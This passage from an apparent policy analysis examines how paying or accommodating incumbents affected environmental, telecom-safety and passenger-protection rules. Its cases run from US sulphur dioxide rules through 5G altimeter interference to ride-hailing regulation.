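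Ackerman and Hassler argued that the scrubber policy would cost tens of billions of dollars and leave the air worse in many populous areas. Smith and Randle replied in *Comment on Beyond the New Deal* (1981) that this analysis mostly concerned a 1978 proposal that the EPA then changed. Under the proposal, emissions in the industrial Midwest would have been 171,000 tons higher in 1995 than under the 1971 rule. Under the final rule they would be 186,000 tons lower, and national emissions would be 14 per cent lower. Smith was an EPA official and Randle a former one, both writing privately. Their Midwestern result depends on dry scrubbing, a cheaper technique that American utilities were only beginning to build. When the same model was run with the cost of the older wet method, Midwestern emissions rose slightly.

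The comparison with the 1971 rule makes the coalition look too good, however, because Congress could have chosen a lower limit with optional scrubbers. Smith and Randle say that in the model, the two policies cost almost the same and their emissions differed by 200,000 tons, less than the margin of error. On those figures, the miners' support brought no measurable extra reduction in pollution and added little cost.

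The deal also affected enforcement. New plants had to measure the sulphur in their exhaust continuously. Ackerman and Hassler expected scrubbers to overwhelm inspectors, who could more easily test samples of coal. Smith and Randle thought continuous monitors would be more accurate than sampling, because coal's sulphur content varies so much from lump to lump.

The benefit was hard to remove. In 1990 Senator Alan Simpson of Wyoming, which mines low-sulphur coal, got a clause into law that was supposed to repeal the percentage requirement. But the clause also barred any plant from emitting more than the old rule would have allowed, and in practice only a scrubber could guarantee that. The EPA had three years to write a replacement but had not done so by January 1998.

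### Free permits under a fixed cap, 1990

Sulphur dioxide can drift for hundreds of miles before it falls as acid rain. Throughout the 1980s, senators and representatives from the Northeast and West proposed emissions cuts, and members from coal and car-making states blocked them. But the miners' position was weakening. Average daily employment in eastern mines fell from about 202,000 in 1980 to 115,000 in 1990. In 1989 George Mitchell of Maine, who wanted acid rain controls, replaced Robert Byrd of West Virginia as Senate majority leader, and President George H. W. Bush took office promising to be an environmental president.

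The 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act capped total sulphur dioxide emissions from power stations. The government issued allowances to emit one ton each, which utilities could sell or save for later years. The programme covered the 261 dirtiest generating units from 1995 and nearly all fossil-fuel plants, including old ones, from 2000, with a long-run cap of 8.95 million tons a year. Utilities got almost all of the allowances free, and their expected value was about $5 billion a year.

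A clause that Joskow and Schmalensee call the "ratchet" kept most of these payments from loosening the rule. It scaled down the allocations to fit a specified total, so a senator who won extra allowances for one utility took them from the others. By 1992 the special provisions had become so generous that the ratchet had to cut basic allowances by almost 10 per cent, roughly twice what most participants had expected.

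Senate negotiators created the bonus allowances by starting each phase a year earlier and giving the resulting extra reductions back to the coal states. Starting the first phase in 1995 instead of 1996 yielded 3.5 million allowances, which Congress reserved for utilities that installed scrubbers and so could keep burning high-sulphur coal. Congress spread the gain from the earlier second phase over 2000 to 2009, when utilities received about 9.4 million allowances a year. The annual total then fell to 8.95 million. Over the whole period, the bonuses cancelled out the extra reductions from starting early but did not change the permanent cap.

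Congress made one exception to the ratchet. Late in the negotiations, it gave power plants in Illinois, Indiana and Ohio another 200,000 allowances a year for 1995 to 1999. These permitted a million extra tons of emissions, about 3.5 per cent of the basic allowances for those years.

Direct aid to miners did much worse. Byrd proposed generous payments to high-sulphur coal miners who lost their jobs because of the law. The administration threatened a veto, and the Senate rejected the amendment by a single vote. Congress instead authorised a smaller fund of $250 million for displaced workers in any industry, and the government had spent less than $29 million of it by May 1995. The miners got another incentive for scrubbers, which helped them only while they stayed in mining.

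Payments do not fully explain why the law passed. Joskow and Schmalensee found that the high-sulphur states received fewer allowances than they would have under plausible alternative formulas, and still failed to stop the bill. Those states were by then in a weak bargaining position. Schmalensee had helped to prepare the administration's proposal and took part in the Senate talks, so he knew the bargaining well but was not a neutral observer. In a later review, *The SO2 Allowance Trading System*, Schmalensee and Stavins (2012) concluded that the programme had performed well, and that much of its cost-effectiveness came from the earlier deregulation of the railways. Cheaper freight had made western coal more attractive in the Midwest, increasing the competition that the eastern mines had tried to stop in 1977.

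### The Waxman–Markey climate bill, 2009

In March 2009 Henry Waxman and Edward Markey, two Democratic committee chairmen in the House of Representatives, published a draft bill to cap greenhouse gases. The draft left open who would receive the emission allowances. After more than a month of talks with other committee members, they introduced a bill in May that differed from the draft in several ways. Together, the Congressional Research Service's *Summary of Waxman-Markey Draft Greenhouse Gas Legislation* (2009), EPA's *Ways in Which Revisions to the American Clean Energy and Security Act* (2009) and NRDC's *The American Clean Energy Security Act* show the changes. NRDC, an environmental group, had campaigned for the bill.

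| Provision | Draft, March 2009 | After the talks, May to July 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on covered emissions in 2020 | 20% below 2005 | 17% below 2005 |
| Renewable electricity | 25% by 2025, up to a fifth of it from energy savings | 20% by 2020, a quarter of it from energy savings, or two-fifths if a state's governor asked |
| Utilities that had to comply | Sales of 1 million megawatt-hours a year or more | Sales of more than 4 million |
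| Domestic offsets | 1.25 tons for each ton emitted | 1 ton for each ton emitted |
| International offsets | 1.25 tons for each ton emitted | 1 ton for the first five years, then 1.25 |
| Allowances | Undecided | About 85% free, 15% auctioned |

The House passed the bill on 26 June by 219 votes to 212. The cap still required a 17 per cent cut in emissions. The House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *The American Clean Energy and Security Act (H.R. 2454)* (2009) lists the 20 per cent electricity standard and the higher sales threshold. C2ES, a climate policy organisation, points out that the bill also kept an economy-wide goal of a 20 per cent cut, though that goal did not bind any particular company.

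An offset is a reduction in emissions outside the cap, for example from planting trees, that a company under the cap pays for instead of cutting its own. A power company that bought 1,000 tons of domestic offsets could have emitted an extra 800 tons under the draft and 1,000 under the bill. The draft included this 200-ton margin because nobody can be sure that an offset represents a real reduction. Flatt (2009), in *On Offsets, New Waxman-Markey Bill is a Mixed Bag*, considered losing this margin the most problematic of the bill's changes to offsets. The EPA estimated that the new ratio would lower the price of allowances by 7 per cent, compared with 3 per cent for the weaker cap, before counting the extra international offsets.

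The free allowances did not by themselves loosen the limit on emissions, because the total number of allowances stayed the same whoever held them. The largest share, 30 per cent by the EPA's count, went to local electricity distributors, which had to pass the value on to their customers. Other shares went to merchant coal generators, oil refiners and industries exposed to foreign competition (Congressional Research Service, 2009). The EPA expected the distributors' share to raise the price of allowances slightly, because customers with lower bills would save less electricity.

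In Power Magazine's *Boucher*, Rick Boucher, a Democrat from the coalfields of Virginia, described what the coal industry had won besides free allowances. He listed $1 billion a year to develop carbon capture, which traps carbon dioxide at the plant, a fund of $75 billion to $100 billion to deploy it, and the 2 billion tons of offsets available each year. He called the offsets "the key" to letting utilities go on using coal until 2020. That is a large quantity compared with the 5.06 billion allowances that Power Magazine reported for 2020. The 2 billion limit was already in the draft, and the talks left it unchanged but made the offsets cheaper to use and allowed more of them to come from abroad.

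Other industries obtained changes too. Waxman and Markey dropped a limit on the carbon content of motor fuel, part of which oil companies had opposed. New coal plants got more time to meet their emission standards. Some provisions became stricter. NRDC noted tougher targets for the energy efficiency of new buildings, with federal fines to enforce them, and a minimum price at allowance auctions.

The evidence cannot show which concession won which vote. NRDC says the chairmen made changes to win both moderates and progressives, and Flatt links the free allowances to moderate and conservative Democrats. The looser provisions got the bill through the House, but the Senate never voted on it. In the terms of the earlier model, the deal raised the chance of passage, but not enough for the bill to become law.

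### Ohio and Illinois pay for nuclear plants

By the late 2010s, cheap gas was pushing some American nuclear plants towards closure. Their owners asked state legislatures for help, arguing that the plants emit no carbon. Illinois and Ohio both agreed to help, but Illinois strengthened its renewable standard while Ohio weakened its own.

Ohio's House Bill 6 became law in July 2019. According to *H.B. 6 Final Analysis* (Walters 2019), electricity customers would pay $150 million a year from 2021 to 2027 to the owner of the state's nuclear plants and $20 million a year to certain solar farms. They would also cover losses at some older power stations, including coal plants that several utilities owned jointly, until the end of 2030. The law cut the renewable standard from 12.5 per cent to 8.5 per cent by 2026, with no requirement afterwards, and wound down the utilities' energy-saving programmes.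 It also left the largest industrial users out when calculating the standard and exempted them from its cost.

An earlier version of the bill would have repealed the renewable standard outright from January 2020, according to the Ohio Legislative Service Commission, which analyses bills for the state's lawmakers. FBT Gibbons' *Impacts of the Repeal of Ohio's Renewable Portfolio Standards with HB 6*, a law firm's assessment, calls the final version friendlier to renewable companies than the first drafts. But compared with existing law, the final version lowered the standard immediately and would later end it.

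Illinois's Climate and Equitable Jobs Act, passed in September 2021, gave three nuclear plants $694 million over five years, according to the Office of Governor JB Pritzker's *Illinois takes bold climate action*. This worked out at about $2 per megawatt-hour, compared with $16 for two other plants under earlier laws, and the state had commissioned an independent audit before agreeing to it. BCLP's *Governor Pritzker Signs Climate and Equitable Jobs Act* reports that Exelon, the owner, cancelled its plans to close two of the plants. The Act also raised the renewable target to 40 per cent by 2030 and 50 per cent by 2040. It required private coal plants to reach zero emissions by 2030 but gave those owned by towns and cooperatives, including the large Prairie State plant, until the end of 2045.

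Part of the difference comes from how each state paid for its deal. Ohio's sponsors added a new charge to electricity bills and, in the early version, removed the charge that funded the renewable standard, which offset part of the cost of the nuclear subsidy. Illinois allowed both charges on bills. BCLP puts Illinois's spending on renewables at an estimated $580 million a year.

The bargains in the two states also involved different groups. Mayer Brown's *Illinois Enacts Comprehensive Climate and Clean Energy Legislation* (2021) describes years of negotiation among climate activists, unions and utilities. Unions had reason to support a higher renewable target because the Act required union-negotiated labour agreements on large wind and solar projects. The parties also had experience with such deals. A 2016 compromise had paired nuclear support with a stronger renewable standard, according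 to Canary Media's *Illinois' new climate bill is ambitious, justice-focused and a model* (2021). In Ohio, the fight over the bill lasted just over three months, according to the Ohio Manufacturers' Association (2019), which opposed the subsidies. Ohio's Republican majority was also less interested in climate policy than the Democrats who ran Illinois, and two states are too few to separate the effect of that difference from the others.

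Corruption cannot explain the difference, since both states had it. In 2023 a federal jury convicted Larry Householder, the Ohio speaker who had pushed House Bill 6 through, over a bribery scheme of about $60 million financed by the plants' former parent company. Illinois's largest electric utility, ComEd, had entered a deferred prosecution agreement over an attempt to influence that state's speaker, and the 2021 Act ordered an investigation into its use of customers' money. Ohio repealed the nuclear payments in 2021 but left in place the cuts to its renewable energy and energy-saving rules.

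Ohio is one of four states that the political scientist Leah Stokes studied in *Short Circuiting Policy* (2020), with Texas, Kansas and Arizona. She argues that many renewable energy laws passed because utilities underestimated how the laws would affect them. Once the effects became clear, utilities and their allies worked to weaken the laws through legislators, regulators, courts and public campaigns. Her account suggests that it is too early to judge a deal when the bill is signed. An incumbent that accepts a target may fight it later, when it starts to cost the company money, and will then know much more about how to weaken it.

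### Germany buys an end date

In 2020 Germany passed its first law setting an end date for all coal-fired power stations, 2038 at the latest. The two big producers of lignite, a soft and very polluting coal, were to receive up to €4.35 billion, including €2.6 billion for RWE, and agreed not to sue over the closures. Owners of plants that burned hard coal could bid for closure payments at auction. The government also promised up to €40 billion to the mining regions, so workers and towns benefited too.

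Critics thought Germany's 2038 deadline for closing its coal plants was far too late, and climate campaigners wanted 2030. It is hard to tell how much the compensation changed, because power stations in the European Union must buy allowances for their carbon emissions, and rising allowance prices might have closed many coal plants before 2038 anyway. The payments may still have been worth making if they removed the threat of lawsuits and gave coal regions time to prepare.

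In October 2022 RWE agreed with the federal government and the state of North Rhine-Westphalia to stop burning lignite in 2030, eight years early, for no extra compensation. In exchange, two units that were due to close at the end of 2022 ran until 2024 to save gas, which had become scarce after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. LEAG, the lignite company in eastern Germany, was under the same law, with the same kind of payment, but kept the 2038 date. It had fewer other businesses to fall back on than RWE, which was investing heavily in wind and solar power.

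Research on carmakers suggests one reason a firm might move faster than it has to. For *Dead End Ahead* (2024), Lütkehaus and Hoppmann interviewed 12 managers at nine established carmakers and 16 industry experts about the European Union's decision to end sales of new combustion-engine cars from 2035. They conclude that a fixed end date helps incumbents adapt by overcoming resistance inside the company and among its suppliers. The date works only if firms believe it will hold. In 1990 California ordered carmakers to sell zero-emission cars, but it amended the order several times, and by the 2000s all the established makers had temporarily given up on battery cars. Interviews with managers cannot show what the firms would have done without a ban, and some economists argue that companies would drop an outdated technology anyway. RWE's decision fits the idea that a credible date can speed up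 a company's plans, although high carbon prices would have pushed it the same way.

### Paying the new industry first

Governments can also pay the firms that will benefit from stricter rules. Jonas Meckling and colleagues, in *Winning Coalitions for Climate Policy* (2015), found that most governments with a price on carbon had first supported renewable energy through subsidies or purchase requirements. They argue that this support gave wind and solar companies money, employees and a reason to lobby for limits on their rivals. The order of events does not prove that the support led to carbon pricing, because a country with many climate-minded voters would be likely to adopt both. Illinois followed the same order between 2016 and 2021.

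The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 tried this on a large scale in the United States, with tax credits for wind, solar, batteries, electric cars, nuclear power and carbon capture. Much of the investment went to districts that elected Republicans, and supporters hoped this would protect the credits if the party took power. In March 2025, 21 House Republicans signed a letter asking their colleagues to preserve energy credits, and companies and trade associations also lobbied for them.

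The defence mostly failed. Nearly all of the Republicans who signed the letter later voted for the tax act that President Trump signed on 4 July 2025. The act limits the credits to wind and solar projects that start construction by 4 July 2026 or enter service by the end of 2027. Buyers of electric cars lost their credit at the end of September 2025. Nuclear plants, batteries and carbon capture kept credits for longer. Their backers included utilities and oil companies, which had been influential in Washington long before 2022.

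The act also extended tax cuts that Republicans had promised, so members of Congress who wanted both the credits and the tax cuts had to choose. The beneficiaries did support the credits, but their representatives cared more about something else in the act. Three years may also have been too short for a new industry to gain much political influence. Either way, a government that gives out benefits now in the hope of strict rules later should expect to have to defend the benefits before it gets the rules.

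### Level, coverage, enforcement and timing

The table compares each deal with the law or draft that came before it.

| Deal | Level | Coverage | Enforcement | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scrubbers, 1977–79 | Stricter for new plants | Old plants still outside the national standard | Continuous monitoring at new plants | Applied to plants built after 1978 |
| Acid rain, 1990 | New national cap, with a leak of 1 million tons | Extended to nearly all fossil-fuel plants | Continuous monitoring and large fines | Started a year early, with the gain handed back as bonuses |
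| Waxman–Markey, 2009 | Looser cap, renewable target and offsets | Smaller utilities dropped from the renewable standard | Federal fines added for building codes | More time for new coal plants |
| Ohio, 2019 | Looser | Largest industrial users left out | Little change | Renewable standard ends after 2026 |
| Illinois, 2021 | Stricter | Extended to existing coal and gas plants | New checks on utilities' conduct, but an exception for grid reliability | 15 more years for municipal coal |
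| Germany, 2020 | Coal burning to end completely | All coal-fired power stations | Closure dates fixed in law and by contract | 2038 at the latest, and 2030 for RWE |

Incumbents most often bargained over timing. A later deadline is worth a great deal to the owner of an old plant, and voters may hardly notice it if the headline target stays the same. But a coal plant that runs for 15 more years also pollutes for 15 more years. Setting weaker rules for existing plants did comparable damage in the 1970s, when the strictest limits in the country applied only to new ones.

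Paying incumbents weakened the rule least in 1990, when Congress set a total for emissions and made the claimants divide it. It weakened the rule most in Ohio, where the sponsors offset the payment by cutting what customers spent on renewables. Ohio also had a different legal default, because its old renewable standard would have stayed in force if House Bill 6 had failed. The acid rain law and the German coal exit applied where no comparable rule existed. This fits the model's prediction that deals tighten rules where the default is permission and can loosen them where the default is already strict.

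## What happened to telephone and spectrum safety rules when incumbents were paid?

Telecommunications incumbents have mostly bargained over money and market access, whereas the energy deals were about pollution itself. Physical safety has been a minor issue, limited to emergency calls, radio emissions from antennas and interference with aircraft instruments, so these cases provide less evidence about safety rules than the energy deals do. The dispute over aircraft instruments is still useful because American regulators made nearly the same deal twice, in 2020 and 2026, and paid different groups each time.

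### The Telecommunications Act of 1996

In the early 1990s most Americans bought local telephone service from one of the regional Bell companies, which had belonged to AT&T until an antitrust case broke it up. The Bell companies could not sell long-distance calls to customers in their own regions. Digital technology threatened their hold on local calls, because calls turned into data could travel over cable television networks or through the air as well as over telephone lines.

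Under the Telecommunications Act of 1996, a Bell company could enter the long-distance market if it opened its local network to competitors by meeting a 14-point checklist. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone, radio and television services, called this trade a "quid pro quo" in its *Summary of 14-Point Competitive Checklist*. Long-distance companies, which would face new rivals, also took part in the bargaining. At a later Senate hearing, Ernest Hollings, one of the Act's drafters, recalled that for about two years Bell representatives had come in every Friday and long-distance companies every Tuesday morning. Broadcasters benefited too, because the Act directed the FCC to offer any extra digital television licences to existing stations without an auction.

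One of the 14 points was a safety rule that required Bell companies to give competitors fair access to 911, the emergency number, so that people who switched telephone companies could still reach an ambulance. Bell companies had a reason to comply because they could not sell long-distance service in their regions until the FCC approved their applications. After approval, they had less to lose. The wider aim of lasting competition fared poorly, as large companies bought one another and AT&T largely reassembled itself (Brookings, *Governing the AI transition*, 2026).

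Congress attached several public-interest terms to the bargain. The Act's "universal service" section supports telephone service for people on low incomes and in places that are expensive to reach, and provides discounts for schools and libraries. Another section requires companies to make equipment and services accessible to disabled people. These terms help in an emergency, since a household without a telephone cannot call for help, but they are not safety rules, because they do not limit harm from the technology.

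The clause on radio emissions was a safety rule that restricted local governments rather than companies. Antennas give off radio energy, which at high levels can heat the body. The Act bars states and towns from regulating the siting of an antenna because of its emissions if the antenna meets federal limits. If those limits are too loose, towns therefore cannot correct them. The clause mainly helped wireless companies, which were newcomers. A House committee's report on the 1995 bill already lists a section on antenna siting and emission standards, so the clause does not look like a late concession to the Bell companies or the broadcasters.

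### Calling 911 over the internet

An ordinary telephone line runs to a fixed address, so a 911 call from it can reach the right local dispatcher along with the caller's number and location. Customers of internet telephone companies could plug in their phones anywhere, and some of their 911 calls never reached an emergency operator. In the best-known case, according to Light Reading's *Cable Meets FCC's New VoIP E911 Requirements* (2005), a woman in Florida who used the internet telephone company Vonage called 911 about her sick baby and heard a recording.

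No rule required internet phone companies to offer 911, so they could legally operate without it. In March 2004 the FCC asked whether its 911 rules should cover internet calls. On 19 May 2005 it ordered companies whose service connects with the ordinary telephone network to provide full 911 service within 120 days of the order taking effect. Cable companies lost little, because their technical standard already included it. The order therefore burdened independent firms such as Vonage most, which is the pattern Salop and Scheffman described. But the rule also plainly prevents harm, because emergency calls connect and dispatchers can see where to send an ambulance.

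The independent firms also depended on their competitors, the local telephone companies, which controlled the routing equipment and address databases behind 911. According to its summary of the 2005 order, the FCC (2005) required those companies to open these systems to any requesting "telecommunications carrier", a legal category that it had not applied to internet telephone firms.

The New and Emerging Technologies 911 Improvement Act of 2008, or NET 911 Act, gave internet telephone companies the right to use 911 facilities at the same rates and on the same terms as mobile carriers. It also gave them the same protection from lawsuits as other telephone companies, which John Dingell, who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, presented as a way to help their customers make full use of 911. In return, they accepted a statutory duty to provide 911 service. They had wanted up to a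 year's delay before connecting new customers to 911, according to American City & County's *New law clears the way for VoIP calls to 911*, but did not get it. The fire chiefs' association had lobbied for the Act for four years. The internet telephone companies also supported the final bill, according to Next TV's *House Approves 911 VoIP Bill*.

So the newcomers benefited from this deal, and the incumbents had to share what they owned. Callers probably ended up safer. The Act kept the level of the 2005 rule, gave it a firmer legal basis and allowed no one-year grace period. In October 2008 the FCC extended the right of access to any facility needed for 911, whoever owned it, according to the Benton Institute's *FCC Issues Order Implementing NET 911 Act* (2008). The effect on enforcement is less clear, because protection from lawsuits makes it harder for a caller to get damages after a failed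 call. However, customers of ordinary telephone companies already faced that limit, and the threat of a lawsuit does little to make a company connect calls if it cannot get access to the equipment. This judgement is based on the content of the rules, and confirming it would require counts of failed calls before and after the Act.

The rules were weakest on location. Internet telephone companies relied on an address that the customer registered, so someone who moved and forgot to update it could send an ambulance to the wrong house. In 2005 the FCC promised a later order on finding callers automatically. It strengthened the rules in 2019 but still let companies fall back on the registered address where automatic location was not technically feasible.

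### Paying satellite operators but not airlines

Satellite companies used the C-band, the radio frequencies from 3.7 to 4.2 gigahertz (GHz), to send programmes to television and radio stations. Mobile companies wanted it for 5G mobile networks. In February 2020 the FCC voted 3–2 to auction the part from 3.7 to 3.98 GHz and move satellite services into the top of the band.

The FCC made the auction's winners pay the displaced incumbents, the satellite operators. SpaceNews reported that the FCC estimated moving costs at up to $5.2 billion. Five operators could share another $9.7 billion if they moved early, according to Via Satellite's *FCC Releases Final C-Band Order* (2020). The early payments would go ahead only if companies eligible for at least 80 per cent of the money took part. Three of the five together accounted for 9 per cent, so the payments could not go ahead without the two largest,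 Intelsat and SES.

The payments got the operators to clear the band sooner. The FCC's *Upper C-Band (3.98-4.2 GHz)* (2026) records that all five operators joined the early scheme and met both of its deadlines, in December 2021 and December 2023. Without the scheme, they could have stayed until December 2025. The auction raised $80.9 billion, a record for the FCC, according to Via Satellite's *Intelsat and SES Complete C-Band Spectrum Clearing* (2023).

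Aircraft use the frequencies just above the C-band, from 4.2 to 4.4 GHz, for radio altimeters. An altimeter sends a weak signal to the ground and measures height from the echo. Automatic landing systems use the reading to time raising the nose and cutting the power, and systems that warn of terrain and other aircraft use it too. A 5G mast's main signal can overwhelm an altimeter that does not filter out neighbouring frequencies, and some of the mast's energy can leak into the altimeter's own band, where the altimeter cannot filter it out.

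5G does not displace airlines, but they stood to pay for new equipment, and the 2020 order gave them nothing. The FCC found in that order that its power limits and a gap of 220 megahertz "should offer all due protection" to altimeters, a passage quoted by the wireless industry group 5G Americas in *Mid-Band Spectrum and the Co-Existence with Radio Altimeters* (2021). RTCA, which develops technical standards for aviation, then ran its own assessment with altimeter makers and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). It found "a major risk" of harmful interference on all types of civil aircraft, according to an FAA directive in the Federal Register (2021). On 7 December 2020, the day before the auction was due to open, GAMA (2020), an association of aircraft manufacturers, joined other aviation groups in asking that 5G go ahead with protective measures by the new licence holders.

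The mobile companies postponed their 5G launch from early December 2021 to January 2022. The FAA restricted certain low-visibility landings at 88 airports, and the companies then agreed to hold back transmitters near airports, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Aviation Concerns Regarding the Rollout of 5G Wireless Telecommunications Networks* (2022). Limits on masts around airports delayed full service for more than a year.

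The payments to satellite operators probably made this worse. They brought the first clearing date forward by four years, to the same month as the planned launch, which left less time to fix altimeters. They did not buy anyone's silence about altimeters, since satellite companies had no reason to discuss them. The FCC could have made the early launch conditional on an agreement with the FAA but did not.

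### Was the altimeter hazard real?

Some people thought the aviation side was exaggerating. Jessica Rosenworcel, then the FCC's chair, treated the complaint as, in effect, a shakedown to make telecom companies pay for new aircraft equipment, according to ProPublica. Public-interest groups, including New America's Open Technology Institute and Public Knowledge, told Congress that the FAA had "no empirical evidence", according to Next TV's *Spectrum Groups*. Peter DeFazio, who chaired the House Transportation Committee, defended the aviation side at a hearing in February 2022. He said he and aviation groups had raised the problem as early as 2018, and "Having a dropped call is way less serious than having a dropped airplane", according to Fortune (2022).

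By the time of that hearing, the FAA had cleared 90 per cent of altimeters. The rest were mostly in smaller, older aircraft, many flown by regional airlines. Engineers had designed these altimeters when only weak satellite signals occupied the neighbouring frequencies, so they paid little attention to filtering, as a witness explained in the Eno Center for Transportation's *Communication Breakdown*. The warning about all types of aircraft was therefore too broad, but the hazard to some had a clear physical cause.

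The FAA's later decisions support that reading. In 2023 it barred aircraft with vulnerable altimeters from certain low-visibility landings across the contiguous United States and required airlines to have interference-tolerant altimeters starting in February 2024. *Airworthiness Directives; Transport and Commuter Category Airplanes* (2026) gives the FAA's 2023 estimate that almost 7,000 of about 8,000 affected American aircraft already met the standard. Owners of the others could add filters for about $14,000 each or replace the altimeters for up to $120,000 per aircraft. Aviation groups say operators paid for this round of changes themselves.

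In the fatal 2009 crash of Turkish Airlines flight 1951 near Amsterdam, a faulty altimeter caused the automatic controls to behave dangerously. The fault had nothing to do with 5G, but a bad reading caused by 5G interference could lead to a crash in a similar way. One commenter on the FAA's 2026 rule objected that no systemic interference had occurred under the existing limits. That is weak evidence against the hazard, because mobile companies were limiting their transmission power around 188 airports during those years.

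### Paying aviation as well, 2026

In 2025 Congress ordered the FCC to auction more of the C-band, closer to the frequencies that altimeters use. This time the FCC and the FAA issued their rules together, in July 2026, and the auction's winners must pay aircraft owners as well as satellite operators. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Adopts Upper C-Band Transition Order* (2026), a law firm's summary, and the FAA's *Requirements for Interference-Tolerant Radio Altimeter Systems* (2026) describe the new terms.

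| Term | 2020 order | 2026 orders |
|---|---|---|
| Frequencies opened to 5G | 3.7 to 3.98 GHz | 3.98 to 4.14 GHz |
| Incentives for satellite operators | $9.7 billion | $6.3 billion |
| Payments for altimeters | None | $3.83–5.71 billion (estimate) |
| Limit on energy leaking into the altimeter band | −13 dBm per megahertz | −46 dBm per megahertz, for old and new masts |
| Altimeter standard | None at the time | All altimeters, by December 2030 or October 2034 |

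Power in dBm falls by a factor of ten for every drop of 10 units. The new leakage limit is 33 units lower, so it allows about one two-thousandth as much power. The practical change is smaller, because the mobile companies had already promised to stay below −48 dBm. But that promise was voluntary and would have expired at the start of 2028, whereas the FCC can enforce the new limit.

The FAA based its altimeter requirements on the strongest mast the FCC allows, at a distance of only 35 feet. On a similar scale, the mast's main signal reaches the aircraft at 0.4. A safety margin of 6 raises this to 6.4, and new altimeters must tolerate 9.5. Leakage from the mast arrives at −93. The FAA added 6 for safety and 5 for several masts transmitting together, which gives −82, exactly the level altimeters must tolerate. The FAA rejected requests from CTIA, the wireless industry's trade association, to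 assume larger distances and leave out the allowance for several masts.

Owners receive the altimeter payments only after installing the safer equipment, so the payments do not count as a side benefit. They seem to have made the rule's deadline stricter. Aviation groups first told the FAA that airlines could meet the standard by 2032. In March 2026 they said late 2030 was achievable if rebates were available. The FAA chose 30 December 2030, one day before the new 5G service may begin.

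The FAA gave owners of business jets, helicopters and small aircraft more time than airlines. It had proposed a deadline two years after the airlines' deadline, but after hearing comments it allowed almost four. Until October 2034, some of these aircraft may fly with altimeters that the new signals can disturb, although the FAA may restrict how they use them. The final rule also lets the FAA allow individual operators to miss the deadline in rare cases.

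Aviation had more bargaining power in 2026 because of what happened in 2022. The FAA assumed in its economic analysis that without an altimeter standard the auction would attract no bids, since companies would expect another delay. That is a strong assumption, but a bidder with billions at stake had good reason to want the matter settled first. Rosenworcel was also partly right about money, though a financial interest does not make an objection unsound. NBAA's *Government-Industry Collaboration Key to Workable Radio Altimeter Mandate* states that the association, which represents business aircraft operators, and other groups had sought the rebate, and that owners will have to replace about 58,500 altimeters.

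Canada has also shifted responsibility for preventing interference from 5G transmitters to aircraft. From 2023 it kept transmitters out of zones around its busiest airports. It dropped those zones on 1 July 2026, and its remaining limits protect only aircraft with altimeters that tolerate interference. The FAA thinks this is less safe for aircraft with older altimeters, and responded by restricting American aircraft that have them in Canadian airspace.

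### Retiring the copper lines

Traditional copper telephone lines carry electricity from the telephone exchange, so a simple corded telephone can call 911 during a power cut. Telephone service over fibre or cable stops in a power cut unless the customer has a battery. In this case the incumbents, the companies that own the copper lines, want the new technology. The benefit they seek is relief from maintaining those lines, a duty that also protects callers.

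On 26 March 2026 the FCC voted unanimously to make it easier to retire copper telephone networks, as Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Adopts Copper Retirement, Call Center Onshoring Orders* (2026) reported. Companies may now stop offering copper telephone service to new customers without asking permission each time. They still need the FCC's approval to end service for existing customers, but the order applies a 31-day automatic grant period to every such application. According to Telecom Ramblings, the order also overrides state and local rules that would require a company to keep providing the old service where the FCC has let it stop. Companies must still publish notice of their plans and tell the carriers that connect to their lines, as Telecommunications Law Professionals' *FCC Releases Adopted R&O Modernizing Networks and Services* (2026) explains, but those carriers lost a formal process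 for objecting.

These changes loosen the rules on coverage, enforcement and timing. Their effect on the level of safety required is harder to judge. The FCC promised in its fact sheet on the draft to keep or add safeguards for 911, and Telecompetitor's *FCC Reaches Deregulation Compromise to Hasten IP Transition* describes the result as a compromise that kept safety provisions backed by Commissioner Anna Gomez. Gomez supported the order but warned that a gap in service would be most severe in rural, remote, tribal and low-income communities, where the alternatives are least developed.

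Keeping the old duty would not necessarily keep callers safe, because the copper wires are wearing out. *Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez* (Gomez, 2026) described them as costly to maintain and increasingly vulnerable to theft and natural disaster. A copper line cut by thieves is less useful in an emergency than a fibre line with a battery. *Statement of Chairman Brendan Carr* (Carr, 2026) said that one company alone reported spending about $6 billion a year on copper lines for a dwindling number of customers.

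The effect on emergency calls will depend on whether the replacement works during a power outage and how closely the FCC reviews each application during the 31 days. In June 2026 the FCC also adopted reliability rules for the new internet-based 911 networks (FCC, 2026). Those rules should reduce failures between the telephone network and the dispatcher, but they cannot help a caller whose telephone has no power.

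## What happened to passenger protection when ride-hailing companies struck deals?

Ride-hailing companies such as Uber and Lyft began arranging paid trips in drivers' own cars in about 2012. Most American taxi codes prohibited this because they required anyone selling rides to hold a taxi or hire-car licence. The codes also capped the number of cabs, which kept up the income of people already in the trade, and required fingerprint checks, vehicle inspections and commercial insurance, which protected passengers and other road users. A law that legalised ride-hailing had to replace the old protections, and the companies bargained over the replacements with insurers, taxi owners, unions and trial lawyers.

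### From illegal to licensed

California's Public Utilities Commission, which licenses hire cars, first ordered the companies to stop and fined them. The companies answered that they only ran a platform connecting drivers and passengers. In 2013, after reaching agreements with the companies and taking public comments, the commission created a new legal category, the "transportation network company". According to the Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance's *SB 371* (2025), the commission required these companies to hold a licence, check drivers' criminal records, ban drugs and alcohol, carry insurance and report their trips.

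Ruth Collier, Veena Dubal and Christopher Carter compared this kind of episode across American cities, state legislatures and courts in *Disrupting Regulation, Regulating Disruption* (2018). They found that Uber disregarded the taxi rules and officials then wrote separate rules for ride-hailing, leaving the old ones in force for taxis. They call this outcome "challenger capture" because the newcomer largely prevailed. Passengers and drivers had little power of their own. Uber mobilised them when it wanted legislators to hear from the public, and at other times they depended on the taxi industry or plaintiffs' lawyers to take up their cause.

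This affects how much the legal default is worth to an incumbent. Taxi owners had a ban on paper, which should have let them hold out for favorable terms, but the cars were already on the road, the public liked them, and each month of delay hurt the taxi trade more than it hurt Uber. Collier and her colleagues studied who won these contests, so their comparison cannot show whether passengers ended up safer.

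### Insurers and the waiting driver, 2015

Insurance pays after a crash, so requiring it is a safety rule only in a loose sense. But it limits the victim's financial losses, and a company that has to pay for its drivers' crashes has a reason to prevent them.

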